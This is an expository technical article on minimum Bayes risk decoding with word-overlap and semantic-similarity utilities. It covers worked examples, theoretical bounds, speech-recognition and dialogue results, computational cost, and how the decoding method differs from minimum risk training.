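# Minimum Bayes risk decoding with semantic-similarity utilities, and its instability as a training signal

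## Scoring generated text, and the two procedures called minimum Bayes risk

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a method for choosing one output from a text-generating model. The model produces several candidates for the same input, a scoring function called the utility compares each candidate with the others, and the method returns the candidate with the highest average score. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted it because the output a model rates as most probable is often poor. The utility may count shared words or, in more recent work, use a neural network to compare meanings.

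A second procedure, minimum risk training, uses the same kind of score to train a model. It scores the model's outputs against a known correct text and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Some papers, including some on rewriting search queries, also call this procedure "MBR". Reports that MBR is unstable concern minimum risk training.

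### How a model assigns probability to an output

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input $x$ and the tokens already generated. The probability of a whole output $y$ with $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

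Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$, and the last token is a marker that ends the text. Every factor is below one, so each extra token lowers the product. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.8, the output has a probability of about 0.01.

There are too many possible outputs to list. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are already more possible translations of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. A system therefore needs a decoding strategy, a rule for producing one text from the distribution.

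Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search picks A and produces a text with probability 0.18, though the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes this weakness and adds that greedy search is still widely used.

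At each step, beam search extends each of its partial texts by every possible token and keeps the $k$ most probable results, where $k$ is the beam size. It stops when the most probable of these ends with the end marker. Greedy search is beam search with a beam size of one. A beam size of two would have found the text starting with B.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many draws, whole outputs appear in proportion to their probability under the model, so a set of samples approximates the model's distribution. Two common adjustments favour likelier tokens. A temperature below one shifts probability towards them, and top-$k$ sampling discards all but the $k$ likeliest. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. Beam search remains a standard baseline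 in translation research, where most of the work on MBR decoding began.

### Why the most probable output can be a poor one

Greedy search and beam search are approximate ways to find the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search algorithm that finds it exactly and used it with a translation model to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. They measured quality with BLEU, a word-overlap score out of 100. Greedy search scored 29.3, beam search keeping ten partial translations at each step scored 30.3, and exact search scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one, in which the model stops before producing a word. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which is partly why it scored well.

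A translation model's most probable output can still be rare. An empty output can be the most probable because it needs only one token, the end marker, while a good translation shares its probability with all the other good translations of the same sentence. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely translation models spread their probability by drawing 1,000 samples per sentence. On news text, the distinct translations among those samples covered between 6.9% and 9.1% of the total probability for English and German. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had far less training data, they covered less than 1%. When the samples for a sentence included an empty translation, it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000.

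Stahlberg and Byrne call the empty translations a serious error of the model. But Eikema and Aziz put more of the blame on the rule that picks the most probable output, because samples from the same models match human translations reasonably well in length and word choice.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, strengthen the second view with an argument that holds even for a perfectly trained model. The more good outputs an input has, the less noise in the training data it takes to make a bad output the most probable. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$, so the good translations are more probable as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one third. If the task is instead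 to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with $2^{100}$ equally good versions and the same number of bad outputs, the bad outputs are more probable unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $8 \times 10^{-30}$.

In the same paper, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions of it tuned to follow instructions. Tuning evidently helps, though these are small models by current standards. An empty output is unlike the training text, whereas a single sample is a poor choice because it reproduces that text's mistakes. In the paper's example, if one word in ten in the training stories is misspelled, a sampled story of 100 words will have about ten mistakes, while the most probable story will have none.

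Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, compare the problem to vote splitting in elections, where several similar candidates divide their supporters and a less popular rival wins. In one example, beam search found ten captions for a photograph, which together held less than 1% of the probability. The most probable was "a couple of people that are sitting on a bench", at 0.0023. Letting each caption support the others in proportion to their word overlap changed the winner to "a black and white photo of a man sitting on a bench", which was about a third as probable but shared many word pairs with the rest.

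Picking the most probable output gives no credit for resemblance to the correct text. Kumar and Byrne's *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* shows that it is the best choice when the loss is 0 for an exact match with the correct text and 1 for everything else. Under that loss, a near-perfect translation scores the same as nonsense. Exact match makes sense for short answers. In majority voting, a language model answers a question many times and the most common final answer is chosen. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) observes that this is MBR decoding with an exact-match score. Longer texts need a score that allows partial credit.

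### Families of utility

A utility takes two texts, a candidate and a reference, and returns a number that is higher when the candidate is better, judged against the reference. A loss is lower when the candidate is better; Kumar and Byrne, for instance, use one minus BLEU. In the example used here for all the families of utilities, the reference is "the meeting was postponed until Friday". The first candidate, "the meeting was postponed until Monday", has the wrong day. The second, "they moved the meeting back to Friday", is a fair paraphrase.

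**Word overlap.** BLEU calculates the proportion of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. The Monday candidate has proportions of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, so their geometric mean is the fourth root of 1/3, or about 0.76. The paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its three-word and four-word proportions are zero, which makes its score zero. Researchers often add a small count to avoid such zeros, but a paraphrase that shares few word sequences with the reference still scores low.

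**Token-embedding matching.** An embedding is a vector that represents a text or token, so that items with similar meanings have nearby vectors. BERTScore uses a neural network to compute an embedding for each token in context. It matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token, does the same in the other direction, and combines the average similarities from the two directions. In the paraphrase, "moved" can now raise the score because its embedding is close to that of "postponed". *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) notes that BERTScore is common in summarisation and captioning, while BLEU and COMET are common in translation, and that swapping the candidate and reference leaves BERTScore unchanged but can change BLEU.

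**Learned metrics.** BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT reads the candidate and the reference; the standard version of COMET also reads the source sentence. If human raters consistently mark down translations with a wrong date, such a network can learn to score the Monday candidate below the paraphrase, even though the Monday candidate shares more words with the reference. Learned metrics are not always independent of each other. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) point out in *MBR and QE Finetuning* that BLEURT and the 2020 version of COMET learned from the same human ratings and may therefore tend to agree.

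**Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings.** Here a network turns each whole text into a single vector, and the utility is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

In two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions or more. The paraphrase would score well if the network maps it close to the reference. The Monday candidate might also score well, because the score changes little when a detail barely affects the vector. Borgeaud and Emerson tried an early form of this utility, averaging the internal states of their caption generator to get one vector per caption. This raised BLEU to 28.2, compared with 27.2 for the best setting of ordinary beam search.

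BERTScore, the learned metrics and the cosine are all semantic-similarity utilities because each uses a neural model to compare meaning. Most of the work on search queries concerns the cosine, and the reference there is a passage that the query should retrieve.

### Choosing an output and changing the model

All of these utilities need a reference, but a system translating a new sentence has none. MBR decoding instead uses the model's own samples as references, which Finkelstein and colleagues call pseudo-references. Each sample is usually both a candidate and a pseudo-reference for the others. The method averages each candidate's utility over the pseudo-references and returns the candidate with the highest average. It does not change the model's weights.

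Minimum risk training starts from examples with a known answer, such as a sentence and its human translation. The model generates candidates, the utility scores each against the known answer, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to lower the expected loss. One still has to choose a decoding strategy after training. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) used beam search with a beam size of ten to decode from models trained this way.

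| | MBR decoding | Minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| What serves as the reference | The model's own samples | A known correct text, such as a human translation or the passage a query should retrieve |
| When it runs | Each time the system handles an input | During training |
| What it outputs | One of the candidate texts | A model with changed weights |

Both procedures take an average under the model's distribution, so their formulas look alike. Decoding fixes the candidate and averages over possible references, whereas training fixes the reference and averages over candidates. If most samples contain the same mistake, MBR decoding will tend to return a text with that mistake, but decoding by itself does not change the model. In training, a flaw in the utility changes the weights, and the changed model generates the candidates for the next update, so errors can compound.

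Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding goes back to speech recognition, where Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne published a method in 2000. Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation in 2004, rescoring lists of 1,000 candidate translations per Chinese sentence from an existing system, and described the result as a "consensus translation". An early example of minimum-risk training on text is Smith and Eisner's *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models* (2006), which minimised expected loss against correct answers in parsing and translation. Their translation experiments adjusted only eight weights, far fewer than a modern neural network has. Smith and Eisner credit similar earlier work in speech recognition, and they call MBR decoding an "orthogonal technique", meaning that one can use either without the other.

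The shared name is also old. Byrne's *Minimum Bayes Risk Estimation and Decoding in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, an undated review from the same period, covers both "Minimum Bayes Risk Parameter Estimation" and the decoding method, and calls the two tasks "obviously distinct". Later papers use the names more loosely. Shen and colleagues write "minimum risk training" in their title and abstract, but Finkelstein and colleagues call the same method "Minimum Bayes Risk Training". Papers on conversational query reformulation, the task of rewriting a question asked mid-conversation so that a search engine can use it without the earlier turns, shorten the name to "MBR".

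The claim that MBR is unstable refers to the training method of Shen and colleagues, not to MBR decoding. Finkelstein and colleagues, who use MBR decoding themselves and recommend its outputs as training data, wrote that the training method's gains were modest and that its training was "unstable and expensive". They made this remark in a review of earlier work and reported no experiment to support it, while Shen and colleagues reported significant improvements on all three of their language pairs.

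## How minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses an output

### From expected utility to an average over samples

MBR decoding applies a rule from decision theory: when the outcome is uncertain, take the action with the highest expected utility. The action here is to return a text, and the uncertainty is about which text a good human writer would have produced from the same input. Let $P(r \mid x)$ be the probability that such a writer produces the text $r$ for the input $x$, and let $u(y, r)$ be the utility of an output $y$ when $r$ is the reference. The expected utility of $y$ is

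$$U(y) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, u(y, r)$$

and the best output is the one with the highest $U$. Statisticians often state the same rule in terms of loss. If the loss is $1 - u$, maximising expected utility means minimising expected loss, which they call the Bayes risk.

Nobody can apply this rule directly, because $P$ is unknown and the sum runs over every possible text. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, set out the two approximations that make it practical. The model's own distribution $p$ takes the place of $P$, and an average over $n$ samples $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from the model takes the place of the sum. Searching all texts for the best $y$ is just as infeasible, which is why *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* calls the exact problem "doubly intractable". In practice the method considers only a finite set of candidates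 $C$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, r_j)$$

More samples bring the average closer to the model's expected utility, but they cannot correct for differences between the model's distribution and $P$. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, point out that few studies have examined the use of the model's distribution as an approximation of $P$. The approximation is doubtful when training data is scarce, because many different weight settings then fit the data about equally well. They therefore draw samples from several such models and use all of them to estimate the expected utility. This improved the outputs and reduced hallucinations (fabricated content), and it helped more when the models' predictions were more diverse.

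### The algorithm and a worked example

In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ outputs from the model for the given input. Keep any repeats, because the number of times an output appears reflects its probability.
2. Compute the utility of every output with every output as the reference. This gives a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so the work grows with the square of $n$.
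3. Average each row.
4. Return the output whose row has the highest average.

When the utility measures similarity, minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the most central sample, called the medoid (*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, 2024).

The candidates and the pseudo-references can be different texts. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that separate sets often work better because pseudo-references should represent the model's whole distribution, while weak candidates only add texts that the method should never return. A system can therefore use plain sampling for the pseudo-references and a lower temperature for the candidates.

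Suppose a model can produce only four outputs. Output A has probability 0.34, and B, C and D have 0.22 each. A has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others, and B, C and D have a similarity of 0.8 to one another. Every output has a similarity of 1 to itself.

| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Similarity to D | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
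| A | 0.34 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.472 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.640 |

The expected utility of a candidate is the sum of its similarities, each multiplied by the probability of the output in that column:

$$U(A) = 0.34 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.22 \times 0.2 = 0.472$$

$$U(B) = 0.34 \times 0.2 + 0.22 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.22 \times 0.8 = 0.640$$

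A is the most probable output, but MBR decoding returns B, C or D, which tie for the highest expected utility. If those three split the remaining probability equally, MBR would choose A only when A's probability was above 5/11, or about 0.45. The calculation would be the same if B, C and D were three wordings of one mistake.

With few samples, chance can change the result. If the system draws only three samples, it chooses A whenever A appears at least twice, which happens about 27% of the time. With 100 samples, it chooses A less than 1% of the time.

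### Why an exact-match utility gives majority voting

If the utility is 1 when two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, an output's expected utility is its probability. The method therefore chooses A in the example, with 0.34 against 0.22. When samples replace exact probabilities, an output's average utility is the share of samples identical to it, so the method returns the most frequent output.

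This is of little use for long texts, because identical samples are rare. Eikema and Aziz tested their translation models on held-out sentences from the same sources as the training data, where the models should be most certain. Even there, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered an average of only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair.

Short answers repeat far more often than long ones. In self-consistency, a widely used form of majority voting, the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR decoding with a utility that compares only the final answers. If six of ten solutions end in 42, each of those six has an average utility of 0.6, however much their reasoning differs. Votes can also be weighted, for instance by a reward model's score for each answer, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*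 (2024) treats weighted voting as MBR decoding too.

The equivalence helps explain an earlier experimental finding that self-consistency works better with sampled outputs than with beam search outputs. In plain sampling, the frequency of an answer is an unbiased estimate of its probability under the model. Beam search returns a list of high-probability texts, so counting the answers in that list doesn't give an unbiased estimate. Majority votes can also serve as training data, as discussed later with the other training methods.

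### What the theory guarantees

Ichihara and colleagues analyse how far the chosen output $\hat{y}$ falls short of the best possible output $y^*$. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$U(y^*) - U(\hat{y}) \le 2W + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d \ln d}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the embedding dimension, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move between texts to turn one distribution into the other. Two texts are farther apart when swapping one for the other as the reference could change the utility more.

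The terms containing $n$ shrink as the number of samples grows, eventually in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving them then takes about four times as many samples. $W$ does not shrink, because it comes from using the model's distribution in place of the human one.

The theorem assumes that the utility lies between 0 and 1 and is an inner product of two embeddings with at least four dimensions. Cosine similarity is an inner product of two vectors scaled to length one. With an inner-product utility, the expected utility of a candidate is the inner product of its embedding with the average embedding of the references, so the samples are needed only to estimate that average. COMET, one of the main utilities in translation research, is not an inner product of this kind, so the theorem does not cover it.

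The constants are too large for the bound to explain results at ordinary sample sizes. With 768 dimensions, a common size for sentence embeddings, the term containing $d$ is about 40 at 64 samples, while the shortfall itself can never exceed 1. Even for a perfect model ($W = 0$) and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until about 2,850 samples. The bound was close to the actual shortfall in the paper's simulation, but that used only four dimensions.

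The proof also has a gap. One step requires the chosen output to have at least as high a sample average as $y^*$. This is certain only if $y^*$ is among the candidates, and for a long text it almost never is. The theorem therefore supports only the conclusion that enough samples make the scores of the available candidates accurate.

Ichihara and colleagues also derive a bound for choosing the most probable output, and they suggest that MBR decoding converges faster once $n$ is large enough. With 768 dimensions, $\delta = 0.05$ and unlimited training data, their condition requires about 138,000 samples. The bounds also measure different shortfalls, in utility for MBR decoding and in probability for choosing the most probable output.

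### Bias and diversity

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, ask how accurately the average utility predicts the score that a human would give. For each candidate they take the squared difference between the two, and then average over the candidates. This error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias} - \text{diversity}$$

Bias is the average squared difference between the human score and the utility computed with a single pseudo-reference. Diversity is the average squared difference between those utilities and their mean.

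Suppose a human would score a candidate 0.7, and its utilities against two pseudo-references are 0.5 and 0.8. The mean utility is 0.65, so its squared error is 0.0025. The bias is the average of the individual squared errors, 0.04 and 0.01, which is 0.025. The diversity is 0.0225, and bias minus diversity equals the squared error of the mean, 0.0025. Averaging helps when the individual utilities err in different directions, as they do here. If both utilities were 0.5, the diversity would be zero and the squared error would be 0.04.

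Diversity cannot exceed bias, because the squared error cannot be negative. Kamigaito and colleagues also show that the two share a component, so a change that raises diversity tends to raise bias. Using more unusual pseudo-references to increase diversity may therefore not reduce the error.

Their experiments covered six datasets in translation, summarisation and image captioning, with five ways of generating pseudo-references. They did not have human scores for every candidate, so they estimated the bias from human-written references. Plain sampling had the highest bias on five of the six datasets but sometimes gave the best outputs, which they attribute to its diversity. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 64 raised COMET only from 85.7 to 85.9 on English–German translation, but raised BERTScore from 42.9 to 48.6 on one captioning dataset. In both cases the same metric was used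 to choose the outputs and to score them, which favours the method.

The decomposition concerns how accurate the scores are, but a method can choose well even with inaccurate scores. If a utility underrates every candidate by the same amount, the bias can be large without changing which candidate the method chooses.

### Comparison with beam search

Eikema and Aziz found in 2020 that a simple sampling-based version of MBR decoding was competitive with beam search in translation, particularly when the model was uncertain. Bertsch and colleagues wrote in a 2023 review that, with enough samples, MBR decoding "almost uniformly outperforms" beam search across tasks and metrics.

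Speech recognition, where the method began, had meanwhile gone back to beam search. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2026) compared the two methods on current models, mostly versions of OpenAI's Whisper, with BLEU as the utility. The table gives word error rates on clean recordings of English audiobooks from the LibriSpeech test set. The beam search column shows the best result from beam sizes of 1, 5 and 20.

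| Model | Beam search | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Whisper medium | 5.9% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| S2T small | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 large | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

With only four samples, MBR decoding beat beam search on every Whisper model. On the two non-Whisper models, it was worse than beam search when it used four samples and about equal when it used 64. The advantage may therefore come partly from how Whisper behaves under beam search.

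Other results in the paper suggest the same thing. On two noisy English datasets, and on clean recordings in seven other languages, Whisper large-v3 had identical error rates at all three beam sizes. Jinnai checked these results and attributes them to the model's confidence, which means the most probable token at each step already leads to the text a wider search would find. But Whisper small's error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 6.7% to 8.5% as the beam size went from 1 to 20, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Independent tests with a different implementation of beam search would show how much of the gain is real.

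With background noise as loud as the speech, MBR decoding cut the error rate of Whisper large-v3 on LibriSpeech from 8.1% to 5.7%. It also improved speech translation between Japanese and English. But on the AMI corpus of recorded meetings, its error rate was 56.8%, against 38.0% for beam search. Many utterances in AMI are single words such as "yeah" or "hmm", and most of the increase in errors came from utterances of five words or fewer. Samples such as "yeah" and "yes" have no overlap under BLEU, so the utilities provide almost no basis for choosing an output.

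On LibriSpeech, the choice of utility mattered little. In a test on 1,000 recordings, the error rate was 3.3% with BLEU, 3.5% with BLEURT and 3.4% with the cosine between sentence embeddings, compared with 4.2% for beam search. Using the correct transcript to pick the best of the 64 samples for each recording would have lowered the error rate to 1.3%, so the samples included much better transcripts than those chosen with any of these utilities.

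### When the most representative answer is not the best

A request for advice can have several good answers that barely resemble one another, unlike speech recognition, which has one correct transcript, or translation, where good outputs at least share a meaning. The text most similar on average to all the good answers may be a poor mixture of them. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks for either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, and explicitly not both. Standard MBR decoding with BLEURT chose a reply that mixed the two.

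For example, suppose 50% of a model's replies are emails, 40% are troubleshooting steps and 10% are mixtures of the two. The similarity is 0.7 between two replies of the same kind, 0.1 between an email and a set of steps, and 0.5 between a mixture and either of the other kinds. The expected utility is then 0.44 for an email, 0.38 for steps and 0.52 for a mixture. Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore chooses a mixture, the rarest and worst kind of reply, because it is at least moderately similar to every other reply.

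To measure how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of responses to dialogue and instruction prompts. Each set contained several kinds of response, such as questions and statements, different emotions, or paragraphs, lists and tables, with 25 responses of each kind. They then checked whether MBR decoding would still choose the same response if the set contained only responses of that kind. It did in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT. The test assumes that a good response commits to one kind, which suits the router prompt but not questions where the right reply lays out two options, as it sometimes does.

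They propose three changes to the utility:

- **Cut-off.** Similarities below a threshold count as zero or a small constant. With a threshold of 0.6 in the router example, the expected utility becomes 0.35 for an email, 0.28 for steps and 0.07 for a mixture, so an email wins.
- **Clustering.** The method groups the responses by kind and applies MBR decoding only within the largest group.
- **Structure embeddings.** The method multiplies each utility by the cosine between two embeddings from a network trained to recognise kinds of response. Responses of different kinds then count less towards each other's scores.

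On the constructed sets, the share of choices that were best of their kind rose by 28 to 39 percentage points with clustering and structure embeddings, and by 6 to 12 with the cut-off. For a more realistic test, Eikema and colleagues drew 30 responses per prompt from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Another language model judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, which was text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The table shows how often the chosen response won.

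| Benchmark | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

Only clustering improved on standard MBR decoding in all three rows, and by small margins. The cut-off made the largest gain, reaching 90.0% on MT-Bench, but that benchmark has only 80 questions, so the gain amounts to 11 more wins, and the same method did slightly worse than standard MBR decoding on the other two benchmarks. Eikema and colleagues' explanation predicts larger gains on prompts whose responses vary more in kind, but they found no clear trend when they checked. The constructed sets show that the problem exists, but the benchmarks do not yet show that solving it explains the better win rates.

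Another approach is to compute an answer that need not be among the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) maps each response to a simpler structure, where a formula often gives the best answer. For example, if the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, the best answer is their mean. The paper reports better results with this approach than with choosing among the samples. The approach needs a task with a suitable structure and a loss that fits the task. If the numbers form two clusters, their mean can fall between the clusters, where no answer would be sensible.

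Noisy-channel MBR decoding, which Sakai and colleagues introduced in 2026, deals with a different weakness. Many utilities give a different score when the candidate and the reference swap places, but the standard method compares them in only one direction. Sakai and colleagues rescale the utilities so that they behave like probabilities, and score a candidate $y$ by

$$\sum_{r} P(r \mid y)^{\alpha} \, P(y)^{\beta} \, P(y \mid r)^{\gamma} \, P(r)^{\delta}$$

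$P(y \mid r)$ is the candidate's share of the total utility that all candidates receive with $r$ as the reference, and $P(r \mid y)$ is the corresponding share with the roles swapped. $P(r)$ is high for a pseudo-reference that resembles many candidates, and $P(y)$ is a similar overall weight for the candidate. The exponents set how much each factor counts ($\delta$ is an exponent here, not the error probability used earlier). Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 1 gives standard MBR decoding. The paper also takes the square root of each product and treats this as harmless, but because the products are summed, it can change which candidate is chosen.

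Sakai and colleagues tried nine values of each exponent on 12 translation test sets, with 256 candidates per sentence. The best settings depended mainly on the utility. Giving more weight to the swapped direction helped with BERTScore but generally hurt with BLEU and COMET. Raising the weight of $P(r)$ helped with BLEU and BERTScore. The patterns for BERTScore were similar in summarisation and captioning.

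The gain in quality was small. Exponents chosen on the 2022 English–German test set raised the chrF score, which measures overlap in short character sequences, from 50.05 to 50.18 on the 2023 set. The method also does not address the problem of open-ended answers, because a larger weight on $P(r)$ favours pseudo-references that resemble many candidates, which pulls the choice further towards the consensus.

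## What decoding costs to compute

### Generating candidates and comparing them

MBR decoding has two costs for each input: generating the candidates and comparing them. If generating one candidate costs $g$, scoring one pair of texts costs $s$, and the $N$ candidates also serve as pseudo-references, the total is

$$Ng + N^2 s$$

If the model generates 256 candidates, the system calls the utility 65,536 times. A quality-estimation metric rates each translation against the source sentence and needs no reference, so it takes only 256 calls.

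Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, timed how long it took to generate samples and compare them with COMET as the utility. On one graphics card, 256 samples for a sentence took 1.3 seconds to generate and 1.6 seconds to compare. With 1,024 samples, generation took 4.8 seconds, about four times as long, and comparison took 23.1 seconds, about 14 times as long. Beam search took 0.2 seconds in total. With chrF, which uses no neural network, comparing 1,024 samples took 0.4 seconds, so generation took up nearly all of the time.

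The computation required grows quickly as accuracy improves. Halving the sampling error in the bound from Ichihara and colleagues eventually takes four times as many samples, and therefore 16 times as many comparisons.

With a symmetric utility such as BERTScore, each pair needs scoring only once, which leaves 32,640 pairs for 256 candidates. Duplicate samples also need scoring only once. In Vamvas and Sennrich's data, 1,024 samples contained between 671 and 897 different translations on average, depending on the test set. Even with these savings, the number of utility calls grows with the square of the number of distinct candidates.

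### Why embedding similarity is cheaper

When the utility is the cosine between text embeddings, the system can find the exact winner without comparing any pairs. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of candidate $i$, scaled to length one, so that the cosine between two candidates is the dot product of their vectors. The average cosine between candidate $i$ and all $n$ candidates is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_i \cdot e_j \;=\; e_i \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\right) \;=\; e_i \cdot m$$

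where $m$ is the mean of the unit vectors. The encoder processes each of the 256 texts once, and the system averages the vectors and computes one dot product per candidate. The average includes each candidate's similarity to itself, but this is always 1, so leaving it out would not change the ranking.

Suppose three candidates have the unit vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The second has a cosine of 0.8 with the first, 1 with itself and 0.96 with the third, which average to 0.92. The mean vector is (0.8, 0.467), and its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is also 0.92. The other two candidates score 0.80 and 0.85, so decoding selects the second. The vectors must be scaled to unit length before they are averaged, because otherwise texts with longer vectors would count for more.

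Most of the saving comes from running the encoder once per text. Even the full table of 65,536 dot products takes about 50 million multiplications with 768-dimensional embeddings. An encoder with 300 million weights does several times as many to process a single token.

The identity holds only if the score is linear in the reference's vector, and BLEURT has no such vector. BLEURT is a cross-encoder, which takes the candidate and the reference as one input, so its representation of the reference depends on the candidate. Every pair therefore needs its own pass through the whole network.

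COMET is an intermediate case. It encodes the source, candidate and reference separately, so a system can store and reuse the vectors, but a small nonlinear network still has to compute a score from the three vectors for every pair. With BERTScore, a system can also encode each text once, but it has to match the tokens again for each pair.

| Metric | Passes through the large network, 256 candidates | Work for each pair | Does a mean reference give the same result? |
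|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between embeddings | 256 | None | Yes, exactly |
| COMET | 257, including the source | Small network | Approximately |
| BLEURT | 65,536 | Whole network | It has no separate reference vector to average |
| Quality estimation | 256 | None | It uses no references |

Shu and Nakayama (2017) made an early attempt to replace a slow utility with vectors in *Later-Stage Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a small network to encode each sentence separately and predict one minus BLEU from two sentences' vectors. Choosing among 100 candidates with this network gave a BLEU score of 35.70, compared with 35.65 using BLEU itself as the utility. They still computed the full table of pairwise scores, in batches on a graphics card. But their formula is linear in the reference's vector, so scoring each candidate once against the weighted mean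 of the reference vectors would have given the same averages.

### Approximations for other utilities

Vamvas and Sennrich's method, reference aggregation, applies the same averaging to utilities for which it is not exact. For COMET, it averages the embeddings of the pseudo-references and scores each candidate once against that average. A second version uses these scores only to pick the best 20 candidates, then runs standard MBR decoding on those 20 with all the pseudo-references. The table gives results averaged over four translation directions, with COMET as the utility and BLEURT as the measure of quality.

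| Samples | Method | Time per sentence | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Beam search | 0.2 s | 73.17 |
| 256 | Standard MBR | 2.9 s | 74.76 |
| 256 | Aggregation | 1.6 s | 74.56 |
| 256 | Aggregation, then best 20 | 1.7 s | 74.70 |
| 1,024 | Standard MBR | 27.9 s | 74.93 |
| 1,024 | Aggregation | 5.9 s | 74.67 |
| 1,024 | Aggregation, then best 20 | 6.3 s | 74.87 |

With 1,024 samples, aggregation cut the comparison time by 95% and kept 85% of the gain over beam search. Rescoring the best 20 candidates kept 97% of the gain. But standard MBR decoding with 256 samples was faster than aggregation with 1,024 and scored slightly higher, so drawing fewer samples is a strong alternative. With aggregation, generation took 4.8 of the 5.9 seconds.

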